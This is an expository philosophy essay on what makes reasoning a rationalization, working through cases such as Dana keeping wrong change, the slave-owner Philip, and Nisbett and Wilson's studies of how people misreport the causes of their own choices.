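# What Makes Reasoning a Rationalization

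## What it means to rationalize

To rationalize, in the ordinary critical sense, is to offer reasons that make a belief or an act look justified when something is wrong with how those reasons relate to it. For example, a smoker says that the strain of quitting would harm him more than cigarettes do, or a manager who dislikes a candidate decides that the job requires a qualification the candidate lacks. These reasons can be true and are sometimes good, so the fault must lie outside the individual reasons, though philosophers disagree about where.

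*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) illustrates rationalization with a case called Newspaper. Dana buys a paper at a newsstand, and the man selling it accidentally gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She notices right away, and her first reaction is that she got lucky and has no need to point out the error. Then she thinks that he is a fool, and that if he can't hand out correct change, he shouldn't be in the business. Walking away, she remembers that a couple of the papers he sold her last week were wet, so she has been overpaying him and this evens the score. She is also sure that almost everyone keeps the wrong change when the mistake runs in their favour, and that this is how the game goes. But if Dana had watched the man give somebody else too much change, she would not have reasoned this way, and would have thought it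 plainly wrong for that person to keep it.

Most people who hear the story will say that Dana is rationalizing. It is harder to say what makes it so.

### Davidson's neutral sense

In the philosophy of action, the word "rationalization" carries no criticism. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson used it for any explanation of an act by the agent's own reason for doing it. On Davidson's view, such a reason consists of a favourable attitude toward acts of a certain kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) and a belief that this act is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch is a way to do it. Together, the desire and the belief show what made flipping the switch seem worth doing to him. They rationalize what he did only under that description. The same movement of his hand also alerts a prowler he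 doesn't know about, but his reason for flipping the switch is not a reason for alerting a prowler.

A Davidsonian explanation of what Dana did is that she wanted the money and believed she would keep it by saying nothing. This explanation is probably true and there is nothing wrong with it, but it leaves out everything she told herself on the way from the newsstand. We can call this kind of explanation a *rationalizing explanation* and keep "rationalization" for what Dana did while she walked. In a note, Schwitzgebel and Ellis set aside Davidson's usage as an "altogether different" sense, along with the one in English translations of the sociologist Max Weber.

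Both senses depend on Davidson's observation that a person can have a reason for an act, and perform it, without performing it for that reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, we have many reasons for acting as we did, but only one of them is the reason we acted. Davidson concluded that reasons must be causes, because nothing else would explain what singles that one out. Someone who rationalizes in the critical sense may offer any of several presentable reasons, whether or not it is the one they acted on.

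### Kant's quibblers and Jones's doctors

Complaints about rationalizing are old. Benjamin Franklin joked in his autobiography that it is convenient to be a reasonable creature, who can always find or make a reason for what he already wants to do. Immanuel Kant called the habit *vernünfteln*. Sticker's *Rationalizing (Vernünfteln)* explains that this German verb joins *Vernunft*, reason, to a diminutive ending, which suggests using reason in a small or deficient way. The word was much more common in the eighteenth century than it is now, and Kant used it unusually often. Of the fifty-five quotations under the noun in the Grimms' dictionary, thirty-three come from his works.

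Kant did not always use *vernünfteln* ("to rationalize") as a reproach. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, a "rationalizing" judgment is one that claims to hold universally, and such a claim may be legitimate. Elsewhere the word means little more than "reasoning". But in his *Anthropology* Kant defined *vernünfteln* without sound reason as a use of reason that misses its final goal, and in his moral philosophy the word mostly refers to how people use arguments to make their duties suit them. Sticker illustrates this with a story about Kant from Manfred Kuehn's biography. Kant had made it his rule to smoke one pipe a day, but the bowls of his pipes reportedly grew considerably over the years, so he kept the rule while defeating its purpose.

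Sticker draws from Kant the idea that only people who recognize the authority of morality have any use for excuses. Someone who saw nothing to answer for would have pocketed the $20 without trying to justify it. Dana builds a case and adds to it as she walks, which is some evidence that she takes the standard she is dodging seriously. Kant's rationalizer therefore deceives himself in a particular way, by weakening the moral law's hold on him while still thinking himself committed to it.

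The modern term came out of psychoanalysis. Ernest Jones, a follower of Freud, read a paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" to the first psychoanalytic congress, at Salzburg, in April 1908. Freud later wrote, in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), that it had given psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term". The version reprinted in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis* (Jones, 1913) starts from Freud's claim that many mental processes have causes which the person does not suspect. Jones then asked what people do when someone enquires into those causes. Sometimes they find the question silly. A man asked why he wears a tie may say "to keep warm" to humour the questioner, but he thinks the matter needs no explanation. In other cases, Jones argued, people feel that they owe an explanation, because everyone wants a connected and logical account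 of himself, and so they supply "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". He considered calling explanations produced mainly for oneself "evasions" and those produced mainly for others "rationalisations", but he found no sharp line between the two and suggested using the second word for both.

His example of an evasion is a man who grows up among Baptists. The man decides that it is irrational to believe something merely because all his friends do, so he examines the evidence in what seems to him a dispassionate way. The arguments convince him that the Baptists are right, and he takes great offence if anyone says he believes it because his father did. The same arguments seem obviously fallacious to a man from a Catholic home. The first man's upbringing changed which arguments sounded sensible to him, which is a subtler process than making up a reason from nothing.

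The other example is valerian, one of the foul-smelling drugs that doctors gave hysterical patients for centuries. They believed that the womb had wandered and that a bad smell would drive it back into place. Doctors dropped the theory but kept prescribing the drugs. Neurology teachers needed an explanation to give their students, so they called the drugs "antispasmodics", a term whose meaning Jones questioned. They also gave the supposed active ingredient in a sugar coating to hide its unpleasant taste, even though doctors had originally chosen the drugs because they were unpleasant.

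Jones offered these examples as support for Freud, but they support him less than Jones supposed. The valerian story doesn't require a hidden, shameful wish. Tradition explains why doctors prescribed valerian, and the need to tell students something explains the theory. The examples do establish a pattern that doesn't depend on psychoanalysis, in which the reasons people give for a conclusion are not why they hold it. Later philosophers kept this pattern and mostly dropped the psychoanalysis.

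### Having a reason and believing for it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) opens with the usual distinction between normative reasons, which favour an act, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Normative reasons exist whether or not anybody notices them. The extra money belongs to the newspaper seller, and that is a reason for Dana to give it back even if she never thinks of it. Motivating reasons help explain what a person did.

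A critic of rationalization also needs the category of *cited reasons*, the ones a person states for a conclusion, aloud or in private. *Operative reasons* are the ones that actually produce or sustain the conclusion. Dana cites the seller's foolishness, the wet papers and the custom of the game. On the natural reading, her operative reason is that she would like to be nineteen dollars better off. The wet papers might even be a weak reason to think that the seller owes her something, but that would not settle whether they were her reason for thinking so.

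Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call the connection in doubt here *basing*. A person bases a belief on a reason when she holds the belief for that reason. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye imagines two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in an epistemology course and so have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A because of the evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes so. Their evidence is equally good, but Anna's belief is better than Barry's. If Barry now cites his exam marks to a friend as his grounds, he reports the marks accurately but misdescribes why he holds the belief. Most philosophers therefore hold that a justified belief must be based on a good reason, and that merely having the reason is not enough.

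Philosophers disagree about what it is to base a belief on a reason. The most common view is that the reason must cause or sustain the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares the reason to a rope holding up a hanging plant, which may support the belief without having put it there. A person can therefore acquire a belief in one way and later base it on something else. But causing a belief isn't enough to make something its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is rattled, and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is obviously not one of his grounds for it. Ye therefore requires that the reason cause the belief *because* the person takes the reason to support it.

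Keith Lehrer argued against the causal view with the example of a lawyer who trusts fortune-telling cards. The evidence shows that the lawyer's client committed seven gruesome murders, and everybody assumes he committed an eighth. The cards indicate that he is innocent of the eighth, and the lawyer believes them. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves his client innocent of that murder, and he recognizes that it does. But the crimes are so horrible, and the wish to have found the murderer of all eight so strong, that the argument alone could not have convinced him. He holds the belief only because of the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know, through the argument, that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, in which case a reason can justify a belief without causing it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer really believes solely because of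 the cards, he does not know it and his belief is not justified. Marshall Swain tried to save a causal link by arguing that if the cards had played no part, and the lawyer had still held both the belief and the argument, the argument would have caused the belief.

Goldman's verdict seems the better one, at least on the question of why the lawyer believes. But the example poses a difficulty for any quick definition of rationalization. Like Dana, the lawyer reaches his conclusion on one basis and later acquires an argument that his belief does not depend on, yet his argument is sound. Some theories also hold that believing a reason to be a good one for your belief is enough to base the belief on it. On these theories, Dana may well base her belief on the wet papers, provided she sincerely thinks they justify it. Anyone who claims that her cited reasons play no role in her belief must first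 decide whether such theories are right.

### Acts, beliefs and lies

Basing is a relation between reasons and beliefs, but Dana's offence is an act. Schwitzgebel and Ellis therefore treat rationalizing an act as rationalizing a belief about it, such as the belief that it was morally permissible or that it was not foolish. They treat desires the same way. This can feel forced, because Dana seems to be defending her keeping of the money rather than a proposition. But it makes the problem with her reasoning easier to see. Her wish for the money is an intelligible motive for keeping it, so nothing looks wrong if we consider only the act. The problem is that the wish also causes her to believe that she *may* keep the money, though it is no reason to think so.

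The belief also explains why a liar is not a rationalizer. Suppose a friend asks Dana about the money, and she answers that she thought the bill was a $1 bill until she got home. This is a lie, since she noticed at the newsstand that it wasn't, and telling it does nothing to persuade Dana herself that she was entitled to the money. Rationalizing requires some sincerity. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, the person must accept, at least weakly and at least for a time, that the justifications support the belief well enough to make it rational. She may offer them to other people, to herself, or to both.

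"Weak" and "for a time" are vague, and probably have to be. Dana might accept her own case for one city block and feel slightly ashamed of it by the next. Requiring steady, wholehearted conviction would exclude many of the people the word "rationalize" was meant for, but with no condition at all, any cynical press release would count. The distinction between lying and rationalizing also affects what one can usefully say to the person. A liar knows the operative reason and can admit it, while a rationalizer asked for her real reason may sincerely repeat the one she cited.

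### What is wrong with Dana's reasons

Four questions about the newsstand divide the main accounts of rationalization.

On the *causal-inefficacy account*, which Robert Audi's definition represents, to rationalize is to cite reasons that do not explain the belief or the act. If last week's papers had been dry, Dana would presumably still have kept the $20 and given a different reason, so the reason Dana cited does not seem to explain keeping the money.

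She felt lucky first and made the case against the seller afterwards. On the *post-hoc account*, the fault is looking for reasons once the conclusion is settled or favoured. Not everyone accepts that the reasons must come second. On Sticker's reading of Kant, rationalizing can also happen before a decision and corrupt it.

Dana held the seller to a severe standard and her own excuses to a very lax one, and the money is the obvious explanation for both. On the *motivated account*, the central feature of rationalization is that the search for reasons has been biased by something that is no evidence for the conclusion.

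Dana saw the mistake at once and would have condemned anyone else for it. Perhaps she half knew that her excuses were poor, or took care not to find out, as the *self-deception account* requires. Readers of the story know how she would judge a stranger, but people seldom have that information in real life. Sticker argues in *Who is Rationalising?* (2022) that we can never tell from a single judgement that somebody is rationalizing, and have to look for a pattern.

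As Schwitzgebel and Ellis tell it, Newspaper meets the conditions of every one of these accounts, so it illustrates rationalization well but does little to help us choose between them. Small changes to the case would satisfy some accounts and not others. Suppose the wet papers had rankled all week, so that without them Dana would have handed the bill back. Then one of her cited reasons does affect her decision, though her sudden strictness about newspaper sellers still looks like an effect of the $20. Or suppose she decided months ago, with no money in prospect, that people who handle cash must bear the cost of their own mistakes, a rule she would apply to anyone, including herself. At the newsstand she merely applies it. Many would think her rule a bad one, but few would say that she was rationalizing. Or suppose she doesn't suspect herself at all, and would be astonished to learn how differently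 she judges strangers. Then she isn't hiding anything she knows, and whether she is still rationalizing depends on which of the four questions one thinks the charge was about.

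## Giving reasons that did not move you

The simplest complaint about Dana is that her reasons had nothing to do with what she did. She brings up wet newspapers, but they are not why she kept the money. This complaint requires no theory of her wishes, and it holds whether she thought of the newspapers before or after she decided.

Audi (1985), in *Rationalization and rationality*, turned the complaint into a philosophical analysis, treating a rationalization of a past act as a "purported account" of it. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, finds this analysis plausible. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that Audi and some later writers see rationalization as a gap between the justifications a person offers for an act or attitude and what really explains it.

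Together these ideas commit a causal-inefficacy account to at least three conditions. Suppose a man who missed his cousin's wedding says that he had a deadline at work. First, he must be giving the deadline as his reason for staying away. If he is only observing that the deadline counted in favour of staying at home, he has made no claim about himself that could be false. Second, the deadline must make his absence look reasonable. If he had blamed a hangover he didn't have, he would have given a false explanation of his absence but not a justification. Third, the deadline must not be what kept him away. If it was, "I had a deadline" is an ordinary rationalizing explanation in Davidson's sense, which is unobjectionable.

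Under these conditions, the deadline may be real and may even be an adequate excuse. The conditions also don't restrict what actually kept him away. In *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, Summers (2017) lists many things that people may act on while telling themselves otherwise, including habits, emotions, stereotypes, evolutionary pressures, and justifications other than the ones they think they are acting on. So a woman might lend her brother money out of loyalty and sincerely explain that it is a sound investment. She is rationalizing even though her operative reason is at least as good as the one she cites. Calling this rationalization seems harsh if the word is a criticism, but she is mistaken about herself. If the investment goes bad, she may be surprised to find that she is willing to lend to him again.

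### Causes that are "very different"

Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a fuller definition in 2015, when he and Ellis were still working on their paper. A person rationalizes a claim P if and only if:

1. she believes P;
2. she tries explicitly to justify this belief, so as to make it appear rational to herself or to others;
3. in the course of this she accepts some justification as the rational basis of her belief;
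4. the causes of her belief are "very different" from the basis she offers.

The phrase "appear rational" caused some trouble because someone who tries to appear honest usually knows that she isn't, while many rationalizers don't know that their beliefs aren't rational. Schwitzgebel conceded that the wording was less than ideal. He meant a goal that the person need not be aware of, like keeping one's balance while walking. On his view, an attempt at justification can start out insincere, but a person who never comes to accept what she says is not rationalizing. Sour grapes may be an in-between case, because people often half accept that they never wanted the thing they failed to get.

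Ellis's main worry was the clause about causes, which Schwitzgebel worded loosely on purpose. He could have said that the grounds a person offers are not among the causes of her belief, but he avoided this because excuses often do have some effect. Thinking about the wet papers may help keep Dana at ease for the rest of the week. Her belief may also have depended a little on her finding an excuse, and she might have turned back if she hadn't thought of one that was even vaguely plausible. A rule that required excuses to have no influence at all would wrongly exclude many people who are rationalizing.

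The same rule would wrongly count some people as rationalizing. You might say that you believe a piece of news because Isaura told you yesterday, when in fact her husband Jeffrey told you, and you were convinced because someone trustworthy had said it. Isaura never told you, so the reason you gave did not move you. But you have your reason nearly right, and nobody would call this rationalizing.

Schwitzgebel therefore looks at the whole causal picture. He asks whether the offered grounds, or close neighbours of them, play a major role in the belief, or the role one would hope for. Grounds can play a major role without playing the one we would hope for. Someone might drop a belief if she ran out of excuses for it, yet be satisfied with any excuse. Her excuses play a major role because she would stop believing without them, but not the role one would hope for, because their quality makes almost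 no difference. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, goes further and gives the rationalizer's cited considerations an essential role in forming the conclusion. If he is right, the account has to concern the kind of influence that cited reasons have, and it is wrong to say that they had none.

### The slave-owner's changing defence

Schwitzgebel's case of the Racist Philosopher suits the causal-inefficacy account well. Philip is a nineteenth-century slave-owner who goes to university and eventually becomes a professor of philosophy. Throughout his education he meets ethical arguments against owning slaves, but none convinces him because he always has a defence ready. As his thinking grows more sophisticated, he replaces one defence with another while remaining committed to the view that owning slaves is permissible.

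We have to imagine what Dana would have thought if the papers had been dry, but Philip has given up one defence after another and kept his belief. Each defence may have supported the belief for a while, but none explains why he has held it all along. Schwitzgebel suggests that he holds it because of a selfish or culturally ingrained sense that slavery is permissible. If the sense is culturally ingrained, his defences may not serve any particular wish, because he may simply have absorbed the view from the people around him.

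Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner found a similar pattern in a 2002 experiment, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis discuss. Participants assessed college applicants, some with high college board scores and a mediocre school record, others the reverse. Those who had scored high on a measure of aversive racism tended to assess the applicants more negatively when they were Black. The experimenters then asked everyone how much each criterion mattered. Those high on the racism measure tended to rank whichever criterion a Black applicant was weaker on as the more important. Since their ranking changed with the applicant, it can hardly have produced the low assessments. But these are group tendencies, and they don't identify any one participant as a rationalizer, because someone who had always valued board scores would have given one of the same answers.

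It is not always a bad sign, either, when someone's arguments change and the conclusion does not. Suppose a woman is certain that it is wrong to torture a prisoner for amusement. As a student she argues that torture causes more suffering than pleasure. Later she reads Kant and argues that it treats a person as a mere thing, and later still she doubts that too and looks for a better argument. Her theories change just as Philip's do, and none of them is why she believes that torture is wrong. If she offers the current one as her ground, she meets Schwitzgebel's four clauses about as well as Philip does. Most people would not accuse her of rationalizing, presumably because they think that whatever sustains her belief, perhaps a plain grasp of what torture does to someone, is a good reason for it, but the four clauses do not distinguish a good hidden cause from a bad one.

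### When a wish and a good reason are each enough

Philip could lose any of his defences and go on believing. But a reason can help sustain a belief even if the person would still hold the belief without it. The police suspect Ruth's son of stealing a bicycle on Tuesday evening. Ruth remembers that he was at home with her, and she also can't bear to think of him as a thief. Either the memory or the wish would be enough to make her believe that he is innocent. Helen has a similar memory and wish about her own son, but only the wish sustains her belief. If she didn't mind whether her son was a thief, she would wonder whether she was remembering the right evening. When asked why they think their sons are innocent, both women cite their memories.

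| What the mother has | Ruth (either is enough) | Helen (only the wish counts) |
|---|---|---|
| Wish and memory | Believes he is innocent | Believes he is innocent |
| Wish, no memory | Believes he is innocent | Believes he is innocent |
| Memory, no wish | Believes he is innocent | Does not believe it |
| Neither | Does not believe it | Does not believe it |

Both women would go on believing without the memory, so a critic who asks only whether a belief would survive the loss of the cited reason will wrongly conclude that Ruth, like Helen, is rationalizing. The critic also has to ask whether the belief would survive without the wish, which is why Schwitzgebel and Ellis use two tests, one for the reasons and one for the preference.

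The account should say that Ruth's memory and her wish both sustain her belief, and that she tells the truth about her reason but leaves out the wish. If a cause had to be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither would count as a cause, because she would have held the belief with either one alone. That rule fails in the same way when two stones hit a window together and each would have broken it. Schwitzgebel takes a similar view of people who come to find a proper justification compelling. The justification becomes a new support for the belief, perhaps a redundant one, and he doesn't want to call that rationalizing.

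Two complications remain. First, the wish may lower Ruth's standards, so that a hazy memory seems good enough to her. The memory is then enough only while she has the wish, so she belongs in Helen's column. The second complication is harder to detect because it leaves every entry in Ruth's column the same. Suppose she never thinks back to Tuesday until a neighbour asks her about it. Until then the wish alone sustains her belief, although if she had been indifferent she would have thought back and remembered. Lehrer's lawyer is in the same position, if Swain is right about him. If Ruth tells the neighbour that the memory is why she has believed in her son all along, she is mistaken, and that counts against her on the causal-inefficacy account. But the mistake does not make her belief any less reasonable, because she is no more confident than the memory would have made her.

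Confidence also comes in degrees, and a reason can explain part of it. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, Miguel would have been slightly inclined to think that a certain reason made it rational for him to believe P, but because he favours P on other grounds, he is moderately confident of it. The reason explains only part of his confidence. If the unexplained part is small, Schwitzgebel and Ellis hesitate to call this full-blown rationalization, and they see no sharp line between Miguel and Dana.

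### Which causes count

Schwitzgebel worried that his own definition faced a problem because any belief has more causes than anyone could list. "The" causes of a belief might mean its entire history, or only the one or two causes that happen to be salient, and he doubted that a phrase like "the real reason" would avoid the problem.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses measles and cites the rash. She is on duty only because a colleague has flu. The flu is a cause of her belief and is very different from the reason she gives, but nobody would accuse her of rationalizing. An obvious fix is to count only the causes that explain why she believes this *rather than something else*. That excludes the flu, which would have put her in front of the patient whatever the rash looked like. It also excludes the fact that she learned to read and the fact that she ate breakfast.

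The doctor's diagnosis depends on her medical training as well as on the rash. A doctor with different training might have looked at the same rash and diagnosed something else, much as Jones's Baptist would have found other arguments sensible if he had grown up in a Catholic home. We still say that the doctor believes what she does because of the rash, but we doubt that the Baptist believes what he does because of his arguments. This is presumably because medical training makes people better at recognizing measles, while a Baptist childhood does not make anyone better at telling which church is right. That is a judgement about whether an influence is a good guide to the truth, and someone could know the whole causal history of both beliefs without making it.

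Some critics of causal theories of basing go much further. Defenders of those theories set aside cases like Plantinga's spilled tea by saying that the causal chain in them is deviant. The critics answer that nothing in a causal chain makes it deviant, and that we call it deviant only because we have already judged that the person does not hold the resulting belief for a good reason. They conclude that the causal theory is either false or circular. Someone can criticize Dana without going that far, by treating what influenced her as a causal question and whether that influence had any bearing on whether she may keep the money as a separate one. But then "very different" has to mean different in a way that matters to the truth of the belief, and Schwitzgebel's definition does not say this.

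One could try to identify rationalization without appealing to causes, by asking whether the person had any rational grounds *when she first formed the belief*. Schwitzgebel rejected this because someone may begin with no grounds and later be genuinely and reasonably convinced, and he didn't want to count that as rationalization.

### If reasons are never causes

A more radical objection starts from the claim that reasons cannot cause beliefs or acts. If so, the causes of a belief are always different from the grounds a person offers for it, and anyone who defends an opinion is rationalizing it.

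Sandis's view of reasons might seem to lead to this result. He argues that the reasons on which we act are purported facts about the world, which we weigh when we decide what to do, rather than psychological states such as beliefs and desires. These purported facts may be false. Suppose a woman runs for the station believing that her train leaves in two minutes, but the timetable has changed and the train has already gone. The train's imminent departure was her reason for running, even though it caused nothing because the train was not about to leave. She is not rationalizing when she gives that reason.

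Her *taking it* that the train was about to leave made her run. Schwitzgebel replies to the objection along these lines. He takes no position on whether reasons are causes, because there will always be closely related psychological states, such as responsiveness to those reasons, and "very different" is loose enough to let them count. The woman would have walked if she had thought she had twenty minutes, whereas the man who missed the wedding would have stayed at home even without a deadline. A philosopher who denies that reasons are causes still needs some way to tell these two people apart, and can use it to state the causal-inefficacy account. Sandis doesn't draw the sweeping conclusion either. He thinks his view helps show what is right in psychologists' research on confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of their own choices.

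### Making an argument one's own

Other philosophers reject the causal test altogether. On their view, a person believes something for a certain reason if she has the reason and sincerely endorses an argument from it to what she believes. They point out that "because" has two uses. "The tap is leaking because the washer has worn out" explains the leak. "The tap is leaking because I can hear dripping in the bathroom" gives evidence for the leak, though the sound did not cause it. They think that when we ask for a person's reason for believing something, we are asking for a "because" of the second kind.

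In their example, John expects a promotion next year. When asked why, he sincerely answers that he has shown full dedication to the company. But, perhaps without realizing it, he actually expects the promotion because he believes his boss thinks he is a good golf partner. On the causal-inefficacy account, John is rationalizing. On the endorsement view, his dedication is the reason for which he believes he will be promoted, and his belief is rational if that reason is a good one.

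This view is stricter than it sounds. Suppose someone gives a jury excellent evidence that a man is guilty, but privately thinks the evidence is weak and believes he is guilty because he looks suspicious. She does not believe it for the reasons she gives. On this view, a person already endorsed an argument if she would give it at once when asked. If she would reach it only after long deliberation, she had not yet endorsed it and can't claim to have believed for that reason all along.

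But suppose that John's boss gives up golf, and John, as dedicated as ever, stops expecting the promotion. It is then hard to maintain that he expected it because of his dedication. A defender can correctly reply that John has stopped endorsing the argument and so no longer has that reason. But he has learned nothing that bears on the argument, since the only change is that his boss gave up golf.

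The promptness test has its own problem, because practised excuses come fastest. Philip always has a defence of slavery ready, so by this test he endorsed each defence before anybody asked, and each in turn was the reason for which he believed in slavery. The test also gives him more credit than an honest person who has to stop and think.

The endorsement view also has a more general problem. It holds that sincerely endorsing an argument is enough to believe on the strength of it. Since rationalizing requires some sincerity, the view implies that nobody who rationalizes a belief cites a reason that is not her own. Those who hold it can accept this, but they must then find the fault in the quality of the argument or in whatever made it convincing. In Philip's case, that brings back his selfish or inherited commitment to slavery, now as the explanation of why each new defence looked good to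 him.

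## Finding reasons after the conclusion

People often distrust an excuse just because it came late, without asking what caused the belief behind it. Dana felt lucky before she remembered the wet newspapers, and Philip owned slaves before he learned any of the philosophy he used to defend owning them. The post-hoc account builds on this suspicion by defining rationalizing as looking for reasons once the conclusion is settled or favoured. Schwitzgebel and Ellis agree that rationalization is post hoc, but they think much respectable reasoning is too, so lateness can't be all that is wrong with rationalization.

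### Late for what?

"After the conclusion" can mean after the act, after the belief has settled, or after the person first began to favour one side. Suppose Owen has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but wakes that morning wanting to stay in bed. It occurs to him that the friend has two brothers who can help, that the friend cancelled on him in March, and that his own back has been stiff. By ten o'clock he is satisfied that nobody could expect him to go, and he stays at home.

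Owen is rationalizing as plainly as Dana is, even though only his wish to stay in bed came before his reasons. When he began reasoning, he hadn't yet broken the promise and had no settled belief that he was free to break it. If no excuse had come to mind, he would have got up and gone.

Excuses like Owen's are common because they make the act easier. A dieter decides that today is a special occasion before she takes the cake, and an employee decides that the company owes him something before he pads his expenses. *Ex ante coherence shifts* (2020) argues that people distort the features of their options until one looks better than the others, and that this distortion helps to produce the decision. Owen's back may really have seemed stiffer to him that morning because he was leaning towards staying at home.

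An account that requires the act or the settled belief to come first would therefore exclude Owen. Schwitzgebel and Ellis include him by requiring only that the person favoured the conclusion in advance. But that condition excludes hardly anyone. For example, a juror leans one way during the opening statements, or a doctor suspects measles on first seeing a patient, and both then collect reasons for the conclusion they already favour.

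It is also hard to tell whether the reason or the conclusion came first when someone has met the question before. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think the clearest cases are those in which the issue is new to the person, as it was to Dana. In a sequel to her story, she sees a man called Julio keep extra change that a café worker has given him. She remembers that it was all right for her to keep the newspaper money, sees no relevant difference, and infers that it is all right for Julio too. They do not count this inference as a rationalization, because Dana's reason came before her conclusion and she need not care whether Julio did wrong. But her conclusion about Julio rests on the excuses she made at the newsstand, so it is no better justified than they are.

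### Hunches, proofs and ice cream

Suppose a mathematician becomes convinced that a conjecture is true because it reminds her of a theorem in another field. She later decides that the resemblance was superficial, but by then she has found a proof. We wouldn't say that she was rationalizing, even though she looked for the proof to support a conclusion she already held, and it played no part in forming her original belief.

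Real mathematicians describe similar experiences. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can report on their own thinking, quotes Henri Poincaré on an idea that came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus. He suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea, and any proof he wrote had to come after it.

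Philosophers of science often separate the discovery of a theory from its justification. On this view, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis put it, a chemist may see the structure of benzene in a dream, so long as he can defend the structure to his peers. But the dream may still matter when we assess the chemist himself. If he believes in the structure only because of the dream, his belief does not depend on his good argument for it, as with Lehrer's lawyer and his fortune-telling cards. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also doubt that peers will always reject bad arguments, since quality is hard to assess in moral and philosophical reasoning. And refuting a rationalizer's stated reasons may achieve nothing, as Philip's critics found.

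One difference between the mathematician and Owen is that she would not have found a sound proof if the conjecture had been false, however much she wanted one. Her success is therefore evidence for her conclusion. Owen's search would have failed only if he had run out of excuses, and that had little to do with whether his promise still bound him, so his success is mostly evidence that he is inventive.

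Sometimes it is even reasonable to accept a conclusion one already favours on weaker evidence. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, an Ice Cream Manufacturers' Advocacy Group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader expects the study to be poor, reads it looking for flaws, and infers from fairly light evidence that healthier people probably ended up in the ice-cream group. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say this reader is not rationalizing, because the suspicion is well grounded.

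Light evidence can be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose that four in five studies by manufacturers with a stake in the result have a serious flaw in how they assign people to groups, but only one in five independent studies do. The reader notices an oddity in the list of participants that is three times as common in flawed studies as in sound ones. In a manufacturer's study, the oddity raises the odds of a flaw from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92 per cent. In an independent study, it raises them from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 per cent. The reader can give the oddity the same weight in both studies, yet conclude that the first is flawed and keep an open mind about the second.

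He would be wrong to use his suspicion to decide that the oddity is a flaw and then cite the flaw as independent proof that he was right to be suspicious, because that counts the suspicion twice. A reader who distrusted the study only because the group had once refused him a job could follow the same steps in the same order, but his low standard would not be justified.

### Changing the basis of an old belief

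The mathematician gave up her first reason and found a better one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this *basis shifting*. Someone accepts a conclusion out of bias, explores the question, and is lucky enough to find fully satisfactory grounds, which become the new basis of the belief. They note that philosophers who admit to past bias might defend their present views this way, and that the defence may sometimes be reasonable. But a rationalizer would offer the same defence. Jones's Baptist, for example, thought he had shifted his basis from his upbringing to the evidence.

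One way to check whether the new grounds support the belief is to undermine them. If someone shows the Baptist a serious mistake in his best argument and he becomes less sure, the argument was supporting his belief. If he is exactly as sure as before, it probably wasn't. This is not conclusive, because he might have a good reason and an old attachment that are each enough to sustain the belief, as Ruth had both a memory and a wish.

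Another test is whether he accepts the same kind of argument when he has no stake in the result. If he trusts a kind of historical testimony when it favours the Baptists and dismisses it when it favours someone else, his attachment still determines what persuades him. It also helps to see whether the belief changes in detail. New grounds seldom support everything a person learned as a child, or support all of it equally. A Baptist who now relies on certain documents should be surer of the doctrines they mention than of the others. If he is as sure of everything as he was at fifteen, his belief probably depends little on the documents.

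Asking him is less useful. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research in which people tended to regard themselves as less biased than others, and sometimes showed more bias the less they thought they had. People can also be wrong about whether their reasons or their conclusion came first. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students for their opinions on thirty social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing and added a fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, who argued persistently against the group's view.

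After a discussion, most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned them that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing from the start. Most participants said that the discussion had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported their original position. The converts had changed their minds after hearing the arguments, but they remembered the arguments as support for an opinion they already held. People usually suspect a rationalizer of the opposite mistake, which is to remember reasons he found later as the source of his opinion. So a person's memory of whether his reasons or his conclusion came first is weak evidence, even when it suggests that he was rationalizing.

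### The stockings on the right

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people know why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson ran two studies in shops, presented as consumer surveys, in which they asked passers-by which article of clothing was the best quality and then why they had chosen it. In one, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four pairs of nylon stockings that were identical, though nobody told them so. In both studies, people chose the article on the far right disproportionately often. They chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

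Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which features of the situation would plausibly have caused such a choice, not by observing what went on in their minds. For example, in 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help solve the problem, yet all of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

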